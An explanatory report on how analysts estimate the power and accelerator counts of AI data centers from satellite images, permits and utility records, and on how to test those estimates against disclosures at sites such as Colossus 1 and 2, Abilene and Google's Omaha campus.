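# Testing remote estimates of AI cluster size against disclosed US data centers

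## What remote estimates of AI clusters measure

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers and the machinery that powers and cools them. Many of the largest ones opened since 2024 exist mainly to train and run AI models, which requires accelerators. These are chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors. The number of accelerators at a site limits how large a model its owner can train there and how many users it can serve. Owners often don't disclose that number, so outside analysts try to estimate it.

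To estimate remotely how many accelerators a data center holds, analysts work from the equipment that supports them. The accelerators sit in racks under a roof, but a sharp satellite photograph shows some of what they need, including cooling equipment, electrical equipment and backup generators. Inferring the number of chips from this equipment takes several steps, each of which can go wrong separately.

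### From a photograph to a count

The analyst first finds the site, then identifies and counts the equipment outside its buildings to estimate how much electrical power the computers inside can draw. Next, the analyst works out which type of accelerator the owner probably installed, and calculates the number of accelerators by dividing that power by the amount each one needs. Finally, the analyst judges whether the accelerators are running.

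Analysts usually begin the search for a site with written sources. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers, gives an example in its *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. A data center can look much like a warehouse from above, but a combination of features distinguishes it: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators along its sides, and a substation, whose transformers connect the site to the grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only trucks and loading areas at its edges is probably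 a warehouse.

Counting a data center's cooling equipment requires sharper satellite images than finding the site. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten meters per pixel, are good enough to date the clearing of land and the appearance of buildings. Epoch's analysts want pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. At a site in Abilene, Texas, such an image shows a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the analysts recognized as air-cooled chillers. They then enter the type, size and number of units into a model that estimates electrical power from cooling equipment, since the electricity that computers draw leaves them as heat.

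Power alone isn't enough to determine the number of chips, because some accelerators draw far more than others and the image doesn't show which type a site uses. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner and the opening date. It keeps separate estimates of which companies bought which chips, and it assumes that a quarter passes between sale and installation. It would assume a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7, for a Google site that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025. If the owner has announced the type and number of chips, the analyst can instead calculate power from chips, and Epoch trusts that calculation more.

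The number of accelerators at a site can differ from the number running. A finished building may stand idle, and a working one may temporarily lose some of its power or cooling. In September 2025, images of a data center in Memphis called Colossus 1 showed that its operator had removed some of the chillers and had apparently not yet connected a third substation. Although the accelerators presumably stayed in the building, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site's working capacity about a quarter lower for that autumn and restores it in November, by which time the new substation was due to supply power.

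### The quantities and their names

Much of the confusion about data centers comes from using one word, usually "capacity", for several things. One imaginary hall can illustrate all of them. It contains 10,000 accelerators, its servers need 2 kilowatts per accelerator, and each accelerator has 2.5 times the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used for comparison. Epoch AI uses the two ratios in the table, 1.14 and 1.4, when it has no more specific values.

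| Term | Meaning | In the imaginary hall |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | A chip specialized for AI computation | One Nvidia B200; a server of the type GB200 NVL72 contains 72 of them |
| Cluster | The accelerators at one site, whether or not they all work on one job | 10,000 accelerators |
| Server power | The peak electrical power of the AI servers alone | 10,000 × 2 kW = 20 MW |
| IT power | The peak power of all computing equipment: server power plus networking, storage and other machines | 20 MW × 1.14 = 22.8 MW |
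| Facility power | IT power plus cooling, power-conversion losses and lighting | 22.8 MW × 1.4 = 31.9 MW |
| Peak PUE | Facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity (PUE stands for power usage effectiveness) | 31.9 ÷ 22.8 = 1.4 |
| H100-equivalent (H100e) | Computing capacity expressed as the number of H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance | 10,000 × 2.5 = 25,000 H100e |

An analyst who assumes that the 32-megawatt figure for this hall is server power, and divides it by 2 kilowatts per accelerator, will estimate 16,000 accelerators, which is 60% too many. This can happen even if the analyst reads every image correctly, because companies don't always specify which kind of power they mean. When the AI company Anthropic said in May 2026 that it would have more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, Epoch AI had to presume that it meant IT power.

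The PUE that operators usually publish compares average energy use over some period, whereas peak PUE compares capacities. Epoch expects peak PUE to be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. At Abilene, it settled on 147 MW of facility power and 103 MW of IT power per building, a peak PUE of about 1.43.

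Estimating computing capacity from power also requires knowing which chips a site uses. Amazon's New Carlisle site has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but Epoch AI credits it with less computing capacity (818,000 H100e against 1,019,000). The unit H100e is based on the H100's data-sheet speed of 1.979 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, because Epoch believes most large training runs use the 8-bit number format.

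Each of these figures is an upper limit. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their power capacity over time, because machines idle and need maintenance. The imaginary hall, with 31.9 MW of facility power, would draw about 19 to 26 MW on average. H100e is also an upper limit because it is based on the peak speed in the data sheet, not on measured work.

### Imagery, permits and power records

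Analysts draw on three kinds of evidence. Satellite images show what is on the ground on a given day. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Drones or aircraft can add closer views, including thermal ones. Images can miss some equipment, because operators generally keep water-cooled chillers indoors and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside.

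Permits show what a developer plans to build. A US data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute when they run. The paperwork lists the number of planned generators and the size of each, and often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. A permit does not show whether the plans later changed.

Power records come from utilities, grid operators and the commissions that regulate them. A utility needs permission to build power plants for one customer, and its request shows how much power that customer needs. Fortune (2026) reported in March that new gas plants for Meta's campus in Louisiana still needed approval from the state's Public Service Commission, which had already authorized three earlier ones.

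Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) introduced the main public database built from such evidence, which then covered 13 US sites. A year later it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch estimates that these sites hold about 45% of the world's working AI computing capacity. It counts buildings less than roughly 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator. It also publishes its formulas, so others can check its calculations as well as its results.

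The research firm SemiAnalysis does similar work for its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which it sells to cloud companies, chip vendors and investors. The model covers more than 5,000 facilities, using property records, permits, power usage, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. Outsiders see only the figures SemiAnalysis releases. For example, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put Colossus 1 at roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips, some 30,000 newer GB200 chips, and about 300 MW. Public tests of the method therefore mostly test Epoch's estimates. Epoch uses company statements as well as images and permits, so an estimate may match a disclosure because it was based on that disclosure.

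In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz questioned whether the exercise was worthwhile, arguing that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to extract from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' report, whose author had also worked on Epoch's image analysis, concedes that images cannot show indoor hardware but defends their use for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Heim and Pilz were writing about images, while estimates of chip type rest on purchase data and dates that satellites do not supply. Comparing the estimates with disclosed figures can show how broad they are.

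### Four American sites

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI (xAI in older sources) owns its accelerators, and Anthropic uses them. The cluster has an estimated 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100e. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has published a breakdown by chip type that adds up to 230,000 accelerators, and Anthropic has given a figure of more than 220,000.

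SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was by late November 2026 the largest AI data center known to Epoch AI, with 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100e. In a securities filing, SpaceX disclosed the stages of the data center's growth, starting with about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets as server power.

The Abilene site is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project. Oracle owns the accelerators in the site's eight buildings, and OpenAI uses them. Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the other two began operating around November 1, but Oracle has not given a date to confirm this.

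Meta's Hyperion campus at Holly Ridge, Louisiana, is under construction and not yet operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects that it will have 1,632 MW of IT power in early 2028. The disclosures so far describe plans, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives a much larger figure of 5 GW of IT capacity for the eventual campus.

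The sites test different things. The Colossus disclosures test estimates of the number of accelerators, while Oracle's statements about Abilene mainly test estimates of when buildings begin operating. Hyperion can test only forecasts for now. Dates matter at every site because the figures go out of date within weeks. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. Comparing an estimate for one month with a disclosure for another would confuse estimation error with growth at the site.

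### Why test at home

The accuracy of remote estimates at sites whose owners have published figures matters because other owners have not published any. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and to judge what the restrictions achieve, it needs some idea of how much computing capacity China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes this case and expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate. Public estimates already influence the debate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes a November 2026 report in which Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That percentage is a ratio of two estimates, and only the one for Colossus 2 can be checked against a US securities filing.

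An estimate is hard to act on if its error is unknown. Suppose an international agreement caps any single cluster at 100,000 H100e, and a satellite-based estimate puts a cluster abroad at 130,000. That is strong evidence of a violation if the method is usually accurate to within 10%, but if it is often off by half, the other country may well be complying. A government can't determine the method's accuracy from images of the foreign site.

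A government can test the accuracy of remote estimates on data centers in its own country. Companies there publish figures to satisfy investors and regulators, and the government can ask its own operators for records that it could never get from a rival. Analysts can estimate a domestic site's size remotely, compare the result with the disclosed value, and see which step of the inference failed. The effort is small compared with the harm from a false accusation or from a large cluster that nobody noticed.

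A method that gives accurate estimates in Tennessee or Texas may not be as accurate in other countries. Chinese substations are often inside a building, whereas American ones usually stand in the open. Many countries also have fewer permits for analysts to read, and the chips at Horinger are made by Huawei rather than Nvidia. These differences may make some steps of the method less reliable or leave them without the data they need.

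## What counts as a true value and a fair test

Checking an estimate requires a ground truth, a disclosed value reliable enough to score the estimate against. Outside analysts can't enter Colossus 2 to count the racks, so the value has to come from someone who can, or from someone who supplies or regulates the site. These sources measure different things, and some face more serious consequences than others if their figures are wrong.

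### Seven kinds of disclosure

The table starts with the disclosures that most reliably show what equipment is already in place. Nameplate capacity, in the fourth row, is the maximum output a manufacturer states for a generator or turbine.

| Disclosure | What it measures | Who answers for its accuracy | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filing | Installed equipment, in units the company chooses | The company and its directors | Weeks or months after the date it describes |
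| Earnings call | Capacity delivered or planned | The executives who speak to investors | Every quarter |
| Utility statement | Power the grid supplies to the site | The utility | Irregularly, often when a large customer connects |
| Regulator's equipment list | Generators and turbines on site, with nameplate capacity | The regulator, often relying on the operator's reports | After installation |
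| Permit | Equipment the owner may install | The applicant | Usually before installation |
| Executive's post | Whatever the executive chooses to mention | The executive | At any time, sometimes before the event |
| Press release | Milestones | The company's press office | When the company wants publicity |

Securities filings come first because US law makes a company liable to investors for material errors in the registration statement it files before selling shares to the public. This liability is a stronger safeguard for a count of installed chips than for a forecast. In *S-1/A#2*, an amended registration statement, SpaceX reports 1.0 GW of installed computing equipment on March 31, 2026, but warns that it does not promise to update its forward-looking statements.

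Filings are also slow and selective. SpaceX submitted a first draft confidentially on March 30, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The public version followed on May 20, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), about seven months after the date when Epoch AI believes the first Colossus 2 cluster was in place. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft put the construction cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and that SpaceX removed the figure before publication.

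A private company doesn't have to make such filings, but its suppliers may have to. When xAI was still private, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* traced about 400 MW of the company's gas turbines through Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine-rental firm listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Such a figure is a fairly trustworthy measure of generating capacity but only indirect evidence of how many chips the turbines power.

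Executives on an earnings call also risk lawsuits if they mislead investors, but they speak briefly and seldom define their units. Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings at Abilene came from such a call.

A utility meters the electricity it sells, so it is unlikely to be wrong about the amount. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a May 2025 statement by the Memphis utility that xAI was receiving 150 MW at Colossus 1 and had requested another 150 MW. The utility had no reason to include power that xAI generated itself. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counts roughly 198 MW of gas turbines there in addition to 300 MW from the grid, so an analyst who counted only the grid power would miss about two fifths of the total.

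The same turbines show that permits can be a poor guide to what is installed. xAI had permission for 15 turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image showed 12 in October. Using the permitted number as a count would have given an estimate 57% too low in April and 25% too high in October. A regulator's list of installed equipment avoids this problem if the regulator has inspected the site or the operator has reported honestly.

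Posts by executives vary most in usefulness. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced Colossus 2 as the industry's first gigawatt-scale cluster and promised 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world to exceed…*. Satellite images suggested that the site then had about 350 MW of cooling, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported, and Epoch AI's estimate for mid-June was still only 946 MW of IT power. Musk's breakdown of Colossus 1 is more useful because it gives the number of each type of chip, which no permit or utility statement contains. The best source therefore depends partly on the quantity being measured. A utility is usually the best source for the power a site draws from the grid, but an executive's post may be the only source for the number of accelerators.

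### Ambiguous chips, megawatts and dates

Readers can get the GPU count wrong even from a truthful disclosure if they mistake its unit. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, so a company that reports 50,000 GB200s could have 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean 50,000 GPUs when they speak of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", but it checks other sources each time.

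The 110,000 "GB200 processors" in the first Colossus 2 cluster must be single GPUs rather than two-GPU superchips, judging by their power. SpaceX gave the cluster's "compute power" as about 210 MW, or 1.9 kW per processor. If each processor were a superchip, each GPU would have only 0.95 kW. A B200 can draw more than that, which would leave nothing for the rest of the server.

"Compute power" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI takes the filing's 210 MW as server power and arrives at 239 MW of IT power. If an analyst estimated 239 MW from satellite images and a critic compared that with the filing's 210 MW, a correct estimate would look 14% too high.

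SpaceX does define a related term, "Nameplate Compute Draw", as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their "all-in power draw". The definition excludes cooling, lighting and power distribution losses, so it isn't facility power. SpaceX doesn't specify whether "all-in" covers networking and storage outside the servers, so the figure could be either server power or IT power. The company gives 1.0 GW both for this measure and for the "compute power" of its two Memphis sites, which suggests that the two terms mean the same thing.

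Terms for progress are just as imprecise. "Delivered" may mean that a builder or landlord has handed over a building, possibly before the customer has installed every server. "Live" may mean that the first machines are running in one hall while other halls are empty. "Operational" can mean either of these, or that a site is at full capacity. SpaceX's nameplate figure counts installed chips and explicitly excludes how much they are used, so it includes any that are switched off. An estimate of when a building began operating can differ from the owner's date by weeks merely because the two use different terms.

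### The steelwork at Ajman

In one well-documented case, images appear to contradict a company's disclosure about a data center in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna Data Centers, a large builder of data centers in the region, announced in October 2024 that it would build 20 halls of 5 MW each in the emirate of Ajman. In the announcement, carried in Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*, Khazna promised to complete the project in 15 months and have it operating by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from October 2024 is January 2026, so the two promises are compatible only if some halls were to open early or Khazna was counting from an earlier start.

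The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's statements with satellite images. The company's claim to have broken ground was accurate. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil. In a press release on April 21, 2025, Khazna declared the steel structures complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and in images from May 28 and June 10 builders appear to be covering a dark base layer with concrete. The metal framing was nearing completion only around August 22, four months after the press release, and part of the foundation was still bare.

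According to the report, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The closest image was taken 18 days before the announcement, but the foundations were still unfinished in late May, so that gap can't make the claim true in its ordinary meaning. The April release also moved the completion of the project's "initial phase" to December 2026, which the report calls much more realistic.

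Several trade publications repeated Khazna's claim. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* (2025) attributed it to the company, while TradeArabia stated it as fact. Capacity said instead that the "structural framework" was in place, and its completion dates for two other Khazna buildings were the reverse of MEED's. All three articles drew on the same source, so they do not independently confirm the claim.

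At Ajman, the photograph serves as ground truth for testing the press release. That is reasonable for steelwork, which is directly visible, but it wouldn't be for the number of accelerators, which analysts can only infer from a photograph.

### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test of an estimate must meet four conditions. First, the estimate must be blind, meaning that the analyst published it before the true value was public and made it without using that value. Second, the estimate and the disclosure must describe the same quantity. Third, both must refer to the same date. Fourth, the evidence behind the estimate must be independent of the disclosure.

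Dated forecasts are easy to recognize as blind because nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcome. In November 2025, for example, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. Pages that analysts revise are harder to use. Epoch's current page on Colossus 2 gives 239 MW of IT power for October 2025, but it now cites SpaceX's filing for that period, and 239 MW is the filing's 210 MW multiplied by 1.14. Comparing the two figures would give a perfect score only because one was calculated from the other. A tester needs a copy of the page saved before May 20, 2026.

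An estimate can be blind without being independent. Epoch AI lists 150,000 H100 and 50,000 H200 chips as running at Colossus 1 in February 2025, based partly on Musk's statements. If SpaceX later published the same numbers, the match would show that the company's statements were consistent with one another, but not what analysts can learn from cooling equipment.

Some dependence is less visible. Epoch infers chip types from its ownership records, but its record of xAI's chips comes from its own analysis of xAI's data centers. Epoch says it avoids circular reasoning by relying only on the parts of the ownership records that have other sources. It arrived at its figure of 147 MW of facility power per building at Abilene by comparing six figures between 139 and 190 MW, some from direct reports and others from its models. Using all six may well have improved the final figure, but a test of the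 satellite method would have to score the figure from cooling equipment separately, as it stood before the comparison.

When a site is growing quickly, an estimate and a disclosure from different dates can differ widely even if both are correct. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power at Colossus 2 rose from 490 MW on April 6, 2026, to 946 MW on June 15, so scoring a correct June estimate against a correct April disclosure would produce an apparent error of 93%. Epoch also gives the earliest date on which it expects a site to have reached each power threshold, because new images and filings arrive irregularly. An owner who announces the same threshold a month later doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate.

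### Measuring the error

The simplest result of a fair test is the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value. A ratio of 1 means the estimate is exact, 1.25 means it is 25% too high, and 0.8 means it is 20% too low.

The logarithmic error, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of estimated to true power, is better suited to averaging than the ratio itself. Suppose an analyst estimates one site at twice its true power and another at half. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 suggests a tendency to overestimate that the analyst doesn't have. The logarithmic errors are +0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero. An exact estimate has a logarithmic error of zero.

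Here are five imaginary sites, each with a range that the analyst expects to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Site | True IT power | Estimate | Stated range | Error ratio | Logarithmic error | True value in range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 MW | 120 MW | 90–160 MW | 1.20 | +0.18 | Yes |
| B | 200 MW | 180 MW | 140–230 MW | 0.90 | −0.11 | Yes |
| C | 300 MW | 450 MW | 340–600 MW | 1.50 | +0.41 | No |
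| D | 400 MW | 440 MW | 340–570 MW | 1.10 | +0.10 | Yes |
| E | 500 MW | 650 MW | 480–850 MW | 1.30 | +0.26 | Yes |

The absolute logarithmic errors average 0.21, so the estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.23 (e^0.21).

Bias is error in the same direction across many sites, measured by the average of the signed logarithmic errors. Here that average is 0.17, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.18, so these estimates run about 18% high. Random errors partly cancel when an analyst adds up many sites, but bias doesn't. The five estimates sum to 1,840 MW, 23% more than the true total of 1,500 MW. A small bias can therefore make an estimate of a whole country's computing capacity less accurate than large random errors at individual sites would.

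However, five sites are too few to establish the bias. The errors in the table vary so much that a 95% confidence interval for the average ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.50, so the analyst may have no bias.

Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated ranges. Here it is four out of five, or 80%, although the analyst aimed for 90%. This shortfall is only weak evidence against the ranges, since an analyst whose ranges contained the true value 90% of the time would still miss at least one of five sites 41% of the time. Coverage also needs to be read together with the width of the ranges, because an analyst could reach 100% by giving every data center a range of 1 MW to 100 GW.

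### What a few successes prove

Few sites have both a blind estimate and a trustworthy disclosure, so a test may consist of two or three comparisons. Interpreting them requires a definition of success, preferably one chosen before seeing the results. Success could mean an estimate within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, the accuracy Epoch AI claims for 80% of its IT power estimates.

If a method succeeds at a fraction p of all sites, the chance that it succeeds at n independently chosen sites in a row is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. For two successes out of two, solving p² = 0.05 gives a bound of 22%, so a method that fails at almost four sites out of five would still pass both tests about once in 20 attempts. Five successes out of five raise the bound to 55%. Showing with the same confidence that a method succeeds at at least 80% of sites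 takes 14 successes in a row, or 21 out of 22 if it fails once.

Epoch says it has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and that its estimates were near-perfect in both, so the actual record for this step of the inference is close to two out of two. The 22% bound is somewhat harsh on such a record because it counts a near-exact match and a narrow pass as equal successes, even though a poor method would seldom come very close twice by luck. Still, two good matches can't show how often an analyst will meet an unfamiliar cooling system and misjudge it.

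The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. The eight buildings at Abilene don't count as eight tests if they share a design, since an analyst who is right about one will be right about all of them. Successive stages of Colossus 2 aren't fully independent, because the same company built them and described them in the same filing.

Tuning a model on the same sites used to test it can invalidate the test. For example, a model might predict cooling capacity from the number of fans and their diameter, with one adjustable constant for each. Because two constants are usually enough to fit two values, an analyst with two reference sites can usually match both true values exactly, even if cooling capacity depends on something else entirely. The match is therefore not evidence that the model is accurate, and its estimate for a third site may be far off.

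Epoch's cooling model is less exposed to this than the imaginary one, because Epoch built it from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. But Epoch also says that the model's largest error fell after it tuned the model, partly on the reference data. Some of the reference values were themselves estimates, such as IT power calculated from a number of chips. The remaining errors at those sites measure how well the model fits data Epoch had already seen, and its errors at new sites are likely to be larger. An analyst can measure the difference by setting some sites aside before tuning and scoring the model only on those, or by leaving the model unchanged and testing it when owners disclose figures for other sites.

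## Inferring power from cooling equipment and floor area

Practically all the power a server draws becomes heat. If the hypothetical hall described earlier, with 22.8 MW of IT power, held 50,000 cubic meters of air and nothing else absorbed the heat, the air would warm by 10 °C in less than half a minute. The operator therefore has to install enough cooling for a hot day with every machine at full power. The last stage of that cooling releases the heat outdoors, which is why much of the equipment stands beside the building or on its roof.

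A data center can't keep running more computers than its equipment can cool, so if a photograph shows too little cooling equipment for the power the owner claims, the claim is probably wrong. Ample equipment is weaker evidence that the claim is right, because the owner may have installed spare units or units for computers that haven't arrived.

Epoch AI's cooling model uses ordinary photographs to estimate how much heat the equipment could remove, rather than how much it is removing. Measuring the heat itself would give better evidence that the computers are running. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 with pixels as small as 3.5 meters, as a possible future source of these measurements.

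### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of equipment. In a cooling tower, fans pull air through warm water, and some of the water evaporates, cooling the rest. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine whose fans blow air across coils of refrigerant. An air-cooled condenser has similar coils and fans, but its compressor may be elsewhere. Ordinary versions of both evaporate no water.

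A tower fan generally removes several times as much heat as a dry fan of the same size, because the air also carries away heat through evaporation. A cubic meter of air that warms by 10 °C carries away about 12 kilojoules. If it also picks up 15 grams of water vapor, it carries away about 36 kilojoules more, for a total of about 48 kilojoules, or four times as much. The exact ratio depends on the weather and the design.

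From above, a cooling tower usually looks like a rectangular block with a few fans in a row, each several feet across. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans in a grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists, satellite images with 50-centimeter pixels are sharp enough to identify most features of a data center, but generally not to count the fans on a chiller.

After identifying the type of cooling equipment, the analyst counts the units and their fans, and measures the diameter of the fans and the ground area of each unit. The analyst then enters these measurements into a regression, a formula fitted here to manufacturers' specifications. Epoch AI's formula for air-cooled chillers predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its number of fans, and there is a separate formula for cooling towers.

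Two further formulas turn cooling capacity into electrical power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because power supplies and lighting also heat the building, so the cooling system has to remove more heat than the computing equipment produces. But total cooling capacity should be less than facility power, because facility power includes the electricity for the cooling equipment, whose outdoor fans and compressors release their own heat straight into the air.

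Suppose the imaginary hall has 14 air-cooled chillers that can each remove 1.8 MW of heat, for a total of 25.2 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 22.9 MW, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 32.1 MW. Both estimates are within 1% of the hall's true values.

The overhead can't cause a very large error by itself, because it has to lie between 1 and the peak PUE. If the peak PUE is 1.4, an analyst who assumes an overhead of 1.18 will be wrong by a factor of 1.18 at most. For a hyperscaler with a peak PUE of 1.2, assuming an overhead of 1.10 limits the error to a factor of 1.10. The capacity of each cooling unit and the number of spare units affect the estimate more.

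An error in peak PUE changes the estimate of facility power but not this estimate of IT power. SemiAnalysis cites an industry average PUE of about 1.6 from the Uptime Institute, but warns that the survey largely excludes hyperscalers and counts small and large operators equally. Epoch AI cites an Uptime average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW, and Google reported 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. An analyst who applied 1.6 to a Google site whose peak PUE was 1.2 would overestimate its facility power by 33%.

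The type of cooling also affects PUE, so the default values of 1.2 and 1.4 are only starting points. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. If a site had a peak PUE of 1.4, with cooling accounting for 0.3 of the 0.4 above 1, chillers that needed half as much electricity would lower the peak PUE to 1.25.

### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

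The best-documented test of Epoch AI's model used a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A close-up of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. From these measurements, the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts. The towers' capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The error ratio is 0.994, so the model's figure is about half a percent too low.

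The agreement is close, but the permit doesn't contain a measurement of heat. The convention implies that the water cools by 10 °F as it passes through a tower. If it cooled by 15 °F, the same flow would carry away 318 MW of heat. The permit and the regression both rely on manufacturers' ratings, so the comparison mainly confirms that the analysts identified the towers correctly and that the formula reproduces a nominal rating.

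At Omaha, the estimate of IT power is far lower than the cooling capacity would suggest. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assigns 79 MW of IT power to each of the three completed buildings, for a total of 237 MW. If the peak PUE is 1.2, the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, and the formula converts each building's 210.5 MW of cooling into 175 to 211 MW of IT power, more than twice Epoch's 79 MW.

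Both figures can be right if Google installed much more cooling than its computers currently need. It may want spare towers, a margin for hot and humid weather, or room for chips that draw more power. In that case, the number of towers is a poor guide to the number of chips, even if the model calculates the towers' capacity accurately.

Epoch AI's power data also list 79 MW for the first building at each of Google's Papillion and Council Bluffs sites, and show IT power at New Albany rising twice by exactly 79 MW. This suggests that the analysts use a standard value for a common Google design. If so, an error in that value would bias the estimates for several sites.

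### The published errors

Epoch AI has published four statements about accuracy, and they refer to different things.

| Published accuracy | What it describes | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect | Cooling capacity | Two cases with a known cooling capacity |
| 77% to 118% of the reference value | Predictions of the cooling model | Other comparisons, after tuning; some reference values are themselves estimates |
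| Within a factor of 1.4 for 80% of estimates | IT power | An additional analysis of how accurate the estimates are likely to be |
| Up to twice as high or half as high | Cooling capacity | Differences between operating points in product specifications |

Omaha appears to be one of the two near-perfect cases. The error ratios in the other comparisons range from 0.77 to 1.18, so the largest error is an underestimate by a factor of 1.3.

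The possible factor-of-two error comes from the operating conditions the analyst assumes. A cooling tower removes less heat when its fans turn slowly or the outdoor air is humid, so the same tower can have several capacities. TechSpot attributes the uncertainty to fan speed, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that a satellite image can't show that speed. Epoch reports that it hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

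The figure of 1.4 is more useful for judging an unfamiliar site. It implies an 80% chance that a site estimated at 100 MW has a true IT power between 71 and 140 MW. However, it applies to the IT power estimates in the database, many of which also draw on permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI says, for example, that disclosures about Colossus 1 and 2 are detailed enough for more confident estimates. An estimate from cooling equipment alone could easily be less accurate.

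The figure of 1.4 also implies larger errors than those in the comparisons with reference values. If the logarithmic errors follow a normal distribution and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4, about 32% will be wrong by more than a factor of 1.3, the largest error at the reference sites. The tuning may explain part of the difference. Under the same assumption, fewer than 1% of estimates would be wrong by more than a factor of two. That share is probably too low for cooling estimates, because a normal distribution doesn't account for occasional mistakes about the type of equipment.

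Uncertainty about individual sites also makes growth trends uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the IT power of the largest known AI data center has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024. To test how much measurement error could affect this estimate, its analysts ran 10,000 simulations that varied the power and opening date of each of the six record-holders. Most of the resulting growth factors fell between 1.5 and 2.9 a year. The analysts caution that this range isn't a formal confidence interval, partly because random errors in the dates tend to make growth look slower.

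### What the range for Colossus 1 can show

Colossus 1 in Memphis is harder to estimate than Omaha because it has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's model gives estimates of about 200 to 500 MW for the site, and calls this range consistent with the published figure of 300 MW.

The 300 MW figure falls within the estimated range, but that test is easy to pass because the upper end of the range is 2.5 times the lower end. The geometric mean of the two ends, 316 MW, is close to 300 MW, but the middle of a range isn't necessarily the analyst's best estimate.

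The published 300 MW is also a different quantity from the model's estimate, since it matches the grid supply without the gas turbines. Epoch AI's figure of 340 MW of IT power for the full site implies 476 MW of facility power at the default peak PUE. All three values lie between 200 and 500 MW, so an analyst can't use that range to choose among them.

Another difficulty is that the satellite image in the Federation's report is from October 19, 2025, when some of the chillers were missing and Epoch's estimate of working IT power was only 268 MW.

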